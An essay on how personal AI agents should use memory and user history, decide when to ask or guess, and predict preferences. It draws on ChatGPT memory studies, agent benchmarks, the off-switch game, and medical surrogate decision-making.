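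About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in its specially protected categories, most often about health. Just over half of the memories described something psychological, usually a wish or a goal. One recorded that the user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions. OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless the user asked, but 54% of users with stored memories had at least one in a specially protected category.

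A language model judged that 77% of the memories repeated or paraphrased the user, 14% were logical inferences, and 9% had weak support or none. But even a memory that is close to someone's words can misrepresent them. One person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, but that person may have been buying a present for a nephew. Dash and colleagues also found that the memories overlapped more with the user's history when the comparison included older memories. They suggest that old memories may shape new ones, which would be another feedback loop, although any longer text would produce some extra overlap.

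*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found much the same in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Users had asked for fewer than 5% of 7,051 memories. Some memories recorded a passing symptom as a lasting trait, such as a "persistent dry cough", though fewer than 2% were about symptoms. Users may not object to memories they didn't request, but many probably don't know these memories exist.

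### Is it enough to let users edit their profiles?

Both studies cover ChatGPT's older memory, which was a list of separate entries that could contradict one another. Thurrott quotes OpenAI's example of a user who was both training for a marathon and nursing a sprained ankle. Under the system announced in June 2026, ChatGPT revises its memory in the background and shows the user a summary, which they can correct. This should help with mistakes like the one about Nirvana. Users who read the summary can also check their profile more easily than they could with a list of hundreds of entries.

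ChatGPT's summary of a user may leave things out, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. ChatGPT can list the sources behind a personalised answer, but OpenAI says that this list may be incomplete too. Some users also know too little about chatbot memory to check it. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, one participant wasn't sure whether chatbots had a memory, and even an AI researcher had never used the feature.

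Better displays and clearer explanations could solve these problems, but they wouldn't help when a profile is accurate and the agent misuses it. The user who skims novels would read that entry, agree with it and leave it. A rich user has no reason to delete an entry about their wealth. To prevent these mistakes, users would need to control where the agent applies an entry, for example by letting it consider their finances when budgeting but not when choosing flights. They would also need to see which entries affected a decision, preferably before the agent acts on it.

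Missing entries are harder to spot than wrong ones. Ruth would probably notice the entry "usually declines family events" and object to it, but she might not notice that her quarrel with Dana is missing, because she has never thought of it as a fact about herself that an assistant would need.

Even the corrections she does make may not last. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" makes the information come up less often but doesn't delete its source. If Ruth's agent works similarly, deleting the entry about family events will leave her two refusals in her outbox, and the agent may write the entry again the next time it summarises her email. She would do better to replace it with "since January, wants to see more of her family", so that the agent has something more recent to weigh against the old emails.

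## When should an agent infer and when should it ask?

Ruth would probably tell her agent about the quarrel with Dana if it asked the right question about the invitation. But answering questions takes time, and an agent that asked about every detail would save her very little work. It has to decide which gaps to fill by guessing and which to ask her about.

### The basic rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an early Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment, whichever had the highest expected value.

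The choice between guessing and asking comes down to one line. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is right, L the loss to the user if the agent acts on a wrong guess, and c the cost to the user of dealing with a question. Acting on the guess loses (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs c, assuming that the user gives the right answer. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > c

An agent should ask when the chance of an error times the harm it would do exceeds the burden of asking. Two cases follow, with harm and burden both measured in minutes of Ruth's time.

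| | Which train to book | Which printer paper to reorder |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the guess is right | 80% | 98% |
| Loss if it is wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Average loss from guessing | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 |
| Cost of a question | 2 | 2 |
| Better choice | Ask | Guess |

With these costs, the agent would have to be more than 96% sure of the train before guessing, but only 90% sure of the paper.

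The agent estimated from the two refusals that there was a 75% chance Ruth would decline Dana's invitation. At that probability, if wrongly declining would be worse for her than losing eight minutes, the agent should ask. Missing a family weekend is surely worse than that, though nobody can say how many minutes it equals.

LookOut's option of doing nothing matters when the user hasn't requested anything. Suppose an email to Ruth mentions a meeting, and we score the harm to her as 10 if the agent fails to add an appointment she wants, 20 if it adds one she doesn't want, and 2 if it asks her a question. The agent should do nothing if the chance that she wants the appointment is below 20%, add it if the chance is above 90%, and ask in between. If Ruth is halfway through her tax return, the harm from a question might rise to 8. Asking is then never the best option, and the agent should add the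 appointment if the chance is above 67% and otherwise do nothing.

LookOut let users set these values themselves. It also waited longer before offering help with a long message, because users took longer to read one. When it couldn't identify the day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

### Confident where the record is silent

The rule depends on the agent's estimate of p, which can be badly wrong when the record leaves something out. Suppose Dana asks whether Ruth would mind sharing a room with her. The agent has read years of friendly emails between them and is 98% sure that Ruth wouldn't mind. If the loss is 20 from a wrong answer and 2 from asking Ruth, the agent expects to lose 0.4 by guessing, so it doesn't ask her. But the emails don't mention the quarrel, and the real chance that Ruth wouldn't mind is 60%. The average loss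 from guessing is then 8, four times the loss from asking.

The agent could allow for this. Say there is a chance s that something outside the record decides the matter, and that the agent's guess is then right only half the time. Its chance of error becomes

0.02(1 − s) + 0.5s

If an error carries a loss of 20 and a question a loss of 2, the agent should ask once its chance of error passes 10%, which happens when s is above one in six. The agent can't determine s from the traces, but the subject matter gives some indication. An order history covers most of what matters in buying printer paper, while an inbox covers much less of what matters in a relationship between two cousins.

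Current agents also judge their own chances of success poorly. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps, which are often when an agent sends the email or makes a payment.

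### Why uncertainty gives an agent a reason to consult

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows. In the version from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity only the person can observe. The AI therefore does better by learning what the person wants, and the person does better by teaching it, although neither is rewarded directly.

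*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game of this kind to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for permission, or switch itself off. The game also fits an agent that has drafted an email. Suppose Ruth's agent has written a refusal to Dana and thinks there is a 90% chance that sending it is worth 10 to Ruth and a 10% chance that sending it is worth −40.

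| What the agent does | Expected value to Ruth |
|---|---|
| Sends the refusal | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 |
| Shows her the draft and waits | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |
| Drops the matter | 0 |

Waiting is better because Ruth will stop the email exactly when it would hurt her. The gain of 4 is the 10% chance of an error times the loss of 40 it would cause, which is the left-hand side of the rule for asking. The game leaves out the burden of a question, but waiting would still be worthwhile if that burden were 2.

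Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the person's decision is never worse for the agent than the alternatives, provided the person always chooses correctly by their own preferences. Waiting is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either well or badly, but the gain shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain which it will be.

Because people make mistakes, an agent that is certain enough will act without asking. Suppose Ruth skims her messages and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Waiting is now worth 7.7, still more than the 5 from sending the refusal at once. But if the agent is 99% sure that she wants to decline, sending is worth 9.5 and waiting only 8.9, so the agent sends the refusal without asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this result in the case of a self-driving car carrying a toddler, who shouldn't be able to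 switch it off. The result is much harder to defend when the agent's certainty comes from an inbox with no record of the quarrel.

Later work supports this concern. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is imperfectly rational, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. But as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out, a robot that is very uncertain will defer so often that it is of little use.

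The usual way of training chatbots doesn't encourage this kind of doubt. Developers reward a model for single replies that people rate highly, and according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), this discourages it from asking clarifying questions. *AssistanceZero* instead trains an assistant on an assistance game, in which it helps someone build a structure in the video game Minecraft without being told what they want to build. People judged it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained to imitate examples, and nearly as helpful as a human expert. The method needs a model of how people respond to the assistant, which is easier to build for Minecraft than for family invitations. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same framework to conversation. Users can set separate penalties for having to read a question, having to write an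 answer and receiving the wrong action.

### Do agents ask when they need to?

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It uses a simulated iPhone with 26 apps that belongs to an invented user, Jordan Avery. The agent can read a log of 3,051 things Jordan has done on the phone. Jordan makes 130 requests that leave something out, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow".

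Some of the missing details are inferable, meaning the log contains good evidence for them. For example, Jordan's past bookings show which restaurant is the usual one. Others are ask-only, such as tomorrow's time and party size, which only Jordan knows. The agent can message Jordan, who is played by a language model that answers the agent's questions but volunteers nothing. Where possible, the researchers chose ask-only answers that differed from the app's default, so an agent would rarely succeed by leaving the default in place. Of the 130 tasks, 76 had at least one ask-only detail.

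Each task requires both actions, such as making a booking, and personal decisions, such as booking for the right number of people. The agent succeeds at a task only if it gets all of them right.

| Model | Actions completed | Tasks fully right | Inferable decisions right | Ask-only decisions right | Ask-only details asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% |
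| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 77.6% | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 77.5% | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% |

Claude Opus 5 did more than 90% of what Jordan wanted done, but got every detail right in fewer than half of the tasks. It asked more questions than the other models, but only about one every three tasks. Kimi K3 got 39% of the decisions that required asking right after asking about only 16% of the details, so many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A user who looked only at the results would take these guesses as signs that the agent knew them well.

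Between 23% and 40% of the agents' requests for information were unnecessary, because the answer was in the log, irrelevant or already given. But their questions were nearly always specific and easy to answer.

Ning and colleagues also read two models' failed attempts. Sometimes the agent didn't notice that it had a decision to make. One agent, asked to book a trip "for a few days coming up", accepted the dates already filled in on the app. At other times, the agent noticed that information was missing and guessed. One booked a car for a group of friends, assuming there were at most four people, when there were five. In its written reasoning, Qwen 3.8 27B often considered asking the user and then decided against it.

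Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when Jordan's preferred option was unavailable. They seem to ask more reliably when they meet an obstacle on the screen than when they lack a fact. In Ruth's case, the agent meets no such obstacle, since her calendar shows a free weekend and the email will go through.

### More history or more questions?

Qwen 3.8 27B got 35% of the inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events from Jordan's log, but the full log added nothing further. Its accuracy on ask-only details barely changed. With more history, agents asked fewer unnecessary questions but became no better at recognising what was missing. Qwen's questions covered 33.6% of the ask-only details when it had no history and 21.2% when it had the full log. More history may have made it more likely to guess.

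Ning and colleagues then added a clarification phase, in which the agent had to read the request and the log, list what it couldn't settle, and ask about it before starting.

| | Claude Sonnet 5: before | Claude Sonnet 5: after | Qwen 3.8 27B: before | Qwen 3.8 27B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully right | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Ask-only details asked about | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
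| Share of requests that were necessary | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

With the extra phase, Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Claude Opus 5 did without it, but it also made more requests to Jordan. Across the 130 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's necessary requests rose from about 29 to 96, and its unnecessary ones rose from about 19 to 130 (counts calculated from the percentages). In total, it made 178 more requests and completed 19 more tasks, or about nine extra requests per extra task completed.

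If a request costs Jordan 2, as in the earlier examples, each additional detail the agent learned cost about 5.3. Asking is worthwhile at that rate if a wrong guess means rebooking a train for 50, but not if a wrong guess costs 3. The agent had no such figures in this phase, because its instructions were to ask about every detail that "genuinely" mattered and left it to judge which those were.

These results come from one invented user. The researchers also edited the log wherever its evidence for an inferable detail was weak or mixed, so real records will be harder to interpret. The seven models tested don't include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or anything from OpenAI, and some of those may ask more sensibly.

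Details also don't always divide neatly into inferable and ask-only. Whether Ruth wants to see Dana looks inferable because the record shows two refusals, but it is ask-only because the reason for them no longer holds. Ten iPrefBench tasks involve a changed preference, and agents did worse on personal decisions in those tasks than they did overall, which is roughly what we would expect from HorizonBench.

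### Questions that miss the gap

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents serve different people equally well. The researchers took 74 web tasks and had simulated people, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline, request each one in their own words. The agent saw only the conversation and could ask questions up to five times. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 69% of the requirements when they received the original instructions, but only 44% when the simulated people made the requests.

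The agents asked 609 questions over 3,330 runs, and only 24% of them were about a requirement the user had left out. A question about something the user has already said, or doesn't care about, burdens the user as much as a useful one.

Forcing the agent to ask did not help. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the simulated people's requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. On tasks such as ordering food, where it had received the complete original instructions, its score fell from 58.3% to 47.2% because the simulated user answered with constraints that weren't in the instructions. Showing the model the user's profile did not recover the loss.

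This seems to conflict with the success of the clarification phase in iPrefBench. One likely reason for the difference is that iPrefBench had many gaps that a good question could fill, and the phase directed the agent to look for them. In 60% of the PersonaCUABench cases where a simulated person's request scored lower than the original, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. Only 17% of the losses came solely from things the user had never mentioned. Another 11% weren't really failures, since the user had asked the agent to stop for a review or a draft and the scoring counted this as an unfinished task.

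The rule for asking therefore needs a correction. It assumed that a question removes the whole chance of error, but an agent can ask about the wrong thing or mishandle the answer. If e is the chance of error before the question and e′ the chance afterwards, the agent should ask when

(e − e′)L > c

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of booking the wrong train. Asking about the departure time might cut that chance to 5%, which is worth 0.15 × 50 = 7.5, where 50 is the loss from a wrong booking. Asking whether Ruth prefers the window might leave the chance at 20%, in which case the question is worth nothing, however unsure the agent is about her preference.

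### What an interruption costs

The cost c also varies, partly because Ruth's attention is limited. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search the records for a missing fact, ask the person for it, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it.

Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Say there is a 60% chance that the fact is in the records, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. At some point, the agent should stop looking and ask. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, it should ask at once if the penalty for interrupting the person is up to 1.5 units, after one failed search if the penalty is 3,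 and after three if it is 8.

An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer, whereas searching would take time away from that work. If it finds the answer in the meantime, it can withdraw the question. How rarely an agent asks is therefore a poor way to judge it.

Which question Ruth should answer first depends on what else is waiting. Suppose one errand is urgent but its missing fact is probably in her email, and a second is less urgent but its fact probably isn't. If these are the only two, she may do best to answer the urgent question first. If there is also a third errand that only she can settle, it can be better to start with the second, since an agent will probably find the urgent errand's fact by searching, which leaves her free for the third. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated for each task separately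 always gives the best order. Their method instead estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three simpler rules. It assumes that every answer is correct and that the agents know the odds of finding each fact.

People also differ in how much they mind being asked. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether agents can learn this. Its four simulated users were based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, renamed so that a model couldn't rely on what it knew of the shows. Each user had preferences on 14 matters, such as whether the agent should check before acting or send reminders unprompted, and some of these differed between work and private life. The users reacted to what the agent did over 99 sessions, covering four months of their lives, but never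 stated their preferences as settings.

The agents learned very little. Choosing at random would have matched the user's preference 45% of the time, and four models with no memory averaged 50%. Three memory systems that search past conversations also averaged 50%. Notes kept in a single file, which the agent read in full each time, raised the figure to 59%.

The searches tended to find what a past session was about but miss how the user felt about the agent's behaviour. For example, when one user objected to an unrequested reminder, all the systems stored the objection, but the three that relied on search failed to retrieve it when the agent next had to decide whether to send a reminder. The notes often carried a preference from work into private life or the other way round. When a user wanted different things in the two settings, agents with notes got both right 14% of the time, compared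 with 22% for agents with no memory.

Agents that were told the correct preference in plain words nearly always chose it, but they didn't always act on it. Some still asked too few questions of users who wanted to be consulted step by step. For now, it seems sensible for Ruth to tell her agent directly how often she wants to hear from it, separately for family and work, since her two refusals to Dana don't show this.

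### Preferences that don't exist yet

A more basic objection to the rule is that it assumes Ruth already has a preference she can report when asked. But people form some preferences only by choosing. Ruth may not know whether she wants to spend a weekend with Dana until she has pictured the first evening, talked to her sister and noticed whether the thought of saying no leaves her relieved or disappointed. If her agent messages her between two meetings, she may type "no, too busy" out of habit. The agent would then record an explicit preference, the kind developers trust most, although Ruth had barely considered the matter.

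The off-switch game has the same problem, because its argument for waiting assumes that the person chooses well according to their own preferences. If Ruth hasn't formed a preference, she has nothing definite to base her choice on.

Asking can still be useful, but this affects how the agent should ask. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of getting the invitation wrong if it guesses, and an error would do 50 units of harm.

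| What the agent does | Cost to Ruth | Chance of error afterwards | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0 | 40% | 20 |
| Sends a quick yes-or-no question | 2 | 30% | 17 |
| Gives her the facts and two days to think | 6 | 10% | 11 |

The percentages are invented, and "error" here roughly means an answer Ruth wouldn't stand by after thinking it over. But if reflection changes her answer this much, the longer question is better. An agent that tried only to keep its interruptions short would choose the wrong one.

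In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues at Spotify (2026) propose placing decisions on a "delegation spectrum" to tell which ones need this treatment. The placement depends on three things. The first is whether the user can state their preferences in advance or has to form them by looking at options and reflecting. The second is whether an agent could check that the result is good, as it can with a price but not with a novel. The third is how much is at stake and how easily the user could undo the decision.

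| Decision | Can the user state the preference in advance? | Can the agent check the result? | Stakes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | Yes | Yes | Low | The agent |
| Book a nonstop return flight under $500 | Yes | Yes | Low | Mostly the agent |
| Pick a family health insurance plan | Partly | Partly | High | Agent and user together |
| Choose a film for tonight | Hardly | Hardly | Low | The user |
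| Find a birthday present for a sister | Hardly | Hardly | Medium | The user |
| Plan a honeymoon in Japan | Hardly | Hardly | High | The user, with help from the agent |

The paper proposes this spectrum but does not test it on users, and not all of the rows follow from the rule for asking. Ruth can switch off a bad film after ten minutes, so an agent could reasonably pick one and let her reject it. A reason to let her choose instead is that she may enjoy choosing, or may discover a taste she didn't know she had. An agent can easily compare health insurance prices, but a mistake could cost her thousands, so I would want her to make the final decision even if most of her preferences are clear.

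The spectrum is a sound guide at its two ends. Ruth's agent wastes her time if it asks which printer paper she wants, because she settled that years ago and doesn't care to reconsider. If it plans her honeymoon from her past hotel bookings, it will probably produce a comfortable version of her business trips. Asking her about budget and room size wouldn't fix this, because she will work out much of what she wants while she and her partner look at places and argue about them. A present for her sister raises a further problem, because her sister may care that Ruth chose it herself.

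An agent that hands a decision back to Ruth can still do some of the work. It can look up trains to the hills, check whether the walk has a shorter route for someone with a bad knee, and find out whether Dana would mind if Ruth came only for the Saturday. But it needs to be careful about which options it shows her. If it shows Ruth only three honeymoon destinations, she will form her preference among those three, just as the flights it chose to show her limited what her order history could reveal.

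Dana's invitation belongs near the honeymoon end. Ruth can't easily say in advance what would make the weekend worthwhile, the agent couldn't tell from her calendar afterward whether it was, and Dana might stop inviting her after a third refusal. The agent should raise the invitation with Ruth early in the week, giving her the practical facts, the options between going for the whole weekend and not going at all, and the Friday deadline. It could also mention that she cited work both times she declined before, and ask whether work is still the reason.

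## What should an agent do when it cannot ask?

Ruth may be out of reach when a decision has to be made, perhaps because she is on a long flight or under anaesthetic for knee surgery. Doctors and families face a graver version of this problem when a patient can't speak, and medical ethicists have worked on it for decades.

### How medicine decides for people who cannot speak

Doctors usually look first for the patient's own expressed wishes, ideally in an advance directive, a document in which people record ahead of time which treatments they would accept. If there is none, or it doesn't cover the case, they ask someone close to the patient for a substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. If nobody can tell what that would be, they act in the patient's best interests.

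*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if able, and the claim is that acting on that decision is the right thing to do. Ruth's sister could answer the question correctly and still reject the claim if she thought Ruth's choice would be bad.

The first step often fails because most people never write an advance directive, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and a directive often doesn't fit the situation that arises. Spoken wishes don't reliably reach the patient's file either. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records matched their stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. An agent that relied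 on those records to learn what the patients wanted would usually have been wrong.

### How well do relatives predict?

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies. In each, patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, separately guessed their answers. In one situation, the patient has spent months in a coma after a stroke, on a breathing machine, and will probably never wake. Across 151 situations and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

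Even 68% may overstate how well surrogates know a patient's wishes, because many patients want the same thing. A study of stroke treatment, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, tested 200 pairs of patients and surrogates on four situations. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always guessed yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it. Across the four situations, agreement was little or no better than chance (kappa from −0.02 to 0.18).

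Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule based on what most Americans want, which ignores the individual. It assumes that people want life-saving treatment only if there is at least a 1% chance that it will leave them able to reason, remember and communicate. In the situations where they could apply it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, about the same as the surrogates' 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these situations were easier.

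### Does talking about it help?

The review found that relatives didn't predict patients' wishes more accurately when the patients had discussed those wishes with them. Later summaries report mixed results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates were more accurate after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. The 1994 result may partly reflect that people who discuss dying are already closer. *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, reports that such talks may not make surrogates significantly more accurate and seem only to make them less likely to say that they don't know.

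If that is right, the talks gave people confidence without much knowledge, and twenty years of friendly emails would do the same for Ruth's agent. A conversation about values may also be too general to guide a specific decision. Knowing that someone "wouldn't want to be a burden" doesn't settle whether they would accept a feeding tube for three weeks.

### Do patients want an exact prediction?

Some people care who makes a decision for them as well as what the decision is. Many would let their family choose even if the family sometimes chose wrongly, though this seems to depend on what they know about how often families do. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) cites research in which only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what the patient wants.

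Culture can also affect who people want to make their medical decisions. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* reports that most older Korean and Japanese adults in the studies it reviewed preferred to leave medical decisions to their family. If an agent overrules the family of someone who has made that choice, it goes against that person's wishes, even if it predicts perfectly which treatment they would want.

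*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates, people who had made decisions for a patient. Of these, 21 liked the idea of software that predicts what the patient would want. The other five wouldn't use it because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A recurring theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Ruth may likewise prefer that her sister, rather than her agent, answer Dana, even if the agent would be right more often.

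### A model trained on one patient

The simple rule led to proposals for a patient preference predictor, a program that uses the wishes of people of similar age, sex, religion and other traits to estimate what a patient would want. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of groups and ignores the patient's own values. Earp and colleagues responded with the personalized patient preference predictor, or P4. Developers would further train a language model on text by or about one person, such as emails, blog posts, health records and questionnaire answers, and possibly on purchases and browsing history. They could give the medical material more weight by training on it more times.

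The paper opens with S, a 26-year-old woman whose brain has gone without oxygen. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor based on young women in general might predict that she would not, while a P4 trained on S's own writing might predict that she would.

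Defenders of using a model to predict a patient's wishes point out that relatives are often wrong, that many find the responsibility distressing, and that some patients have no relatives to ask. A model could also draw on far more material than anyone remembers, including material from the past few weeks. Earp and colleagues want the model to advise families in most cases. They also want it to report how sure the patient would have been and to predict how much the patient would have wanted the family involved.

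Nobody had finished and tested a P4 when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Several critics had argued that people perform on social media, so a model trained on posts would learn the performance. Earp and colleagues answer that they had proposed other sources too, and that people also perform in care planning, where they may stress family or faith because somebody is recording what they say. This is fair, but it means that more sources would bring in statements made for more audiences, and the model would need information about which audience each statement was for.

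Even sincere statements can become outdated. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life wishes were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude old material, such as posts from more than a decade ago. That helps only those who remember what they wrote and think to exclude it before they fall ill.

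Another objection is that even a correct prediction isn't enough, because respecting someone means deciding for their reasons, and a model doesn't grasp reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't hold families to this standard. If Grandpa told his daughter that he wouldn't want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, she can respect that without knowing why. The reply works when there is such a statement, but otherwise someone has to extend Grandpa's views to a case he never mentioned, and his reasons are the best guide to how far those views apply.

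Consent is harder still. People can agree to a P4 in advance and choose what goes into it, but the patients who most need one have often planned nothing. In 2024, Earp and colleagues listed four options for these patients without endorsing any: ask the family, use only public material, go ahead regardless, or don't build it. They suggest running the model on a local computer so that no company sees a patient's emails, but this wouldn't help someone whose main worry was that their family might learn what was in them.

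### Retrieve the evidence or predict the answer?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 is unnecessary if the patient's files contain clear evidence of what they wanted, because the family should read that evidence instead. If the files lack such evidence, the P4 is unhelpful, because the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and still answer in something like the patient's voice. It might predict that someone who orders Chinese food and watches horror films would refuse life support, because it has linked the three. The family would have no way to tell this answer from a well-founded one.

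According to Marchegiani, training also discards context, such as when the patient said something, to whom, and whether it was a joke. The proposed alternative, a patient preference retriever, searches the files and quotes the relevant statements with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they favor or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors then decide what the statements mean.

Earp and colleagues' own example of a useful prediction supports using the retriever. They imagine a P4 that explains its answer by citing an email of 6 June 1990, in which John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, like a friend's father after a stroke. The email makes the answer persuasive, and a search could have found it.

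But the evidence may be scattered across forty small remarks about hospitals, independence and an uncle's last year that point the same way, although none would convince anybody alone. A model might notice this pattern where a search would return only fragments. Searches also miss things, as the HorizonBench tests showed. For a family making a single decision, the retriever still looks safer because the family can see when it has found nothing.

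### Tests so far

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first working predictor based on machine learning, developed in Switzerland. It used survey data from 1,811 people to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One version used only demographic facts, another used what a health record would probably contain, and a third used more information about personal preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three versions were more accurate than the participants' own partners. None was a P4, because they were trained on many people's survey answers rather than one person's writing.

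Language models have had mixed results when predicting a person's choices from a sample of their other choices. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of patients' choices between treatments. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), showing language models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a donated kidney barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy in one version of the test and 76% in another, so the decisions did contain information that helps predict the others.

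In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people aged 40 or over train an agent to speak for them about resuscitation. Six couldn't name anyone they would trust to speak for them. Participants told the agent what mattered to them, such as time with loved ones, and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of an illness with relatives in dispute, and made their own choice in each before seeing the agent's.

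They accepted the agent's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 87%, but in nine of those 65 they had just chosen the opposite. Counting those nine as disagreements lowers agreement to 75%. The agent's explanation may have persuaded them, as Yun and colleagues warned can happen. An incapacitated patient can't be persuaded, so 75% is the better guide to how well such an agent would predict that patient's choices. Even that figure comes from people who had answered the agent's questions a few minutes earlier.

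All these tests use hypothetical choices, because nobody can check a prediction about a patient who never recovers. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a researcher named Ahmad who plans to test models on patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. He can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and can say whether it was right. The eventual aim is to be right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives are.

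### Can population patterns fill the gaps?

If one sentence about Americans does as well as a spouse, perhaps an agent should fill the gaps in a person's record with what most people want. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for this. A broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories, a few paragraphs each, and chose which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers varied details such as income and lifespan. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs.

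| Whose choice predicted a person's choice | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4's, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4's, after reasoning | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person's, four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

The model predicted people's choices better than another person did, but it could have done this without any information about them. If 80% of people prefer the first life in a pair and 20% the second, two people picked at random agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Anyone who always names the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 80% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's favourite in 86% to 92% of pairs, and people's answers are also noisier than the model's.

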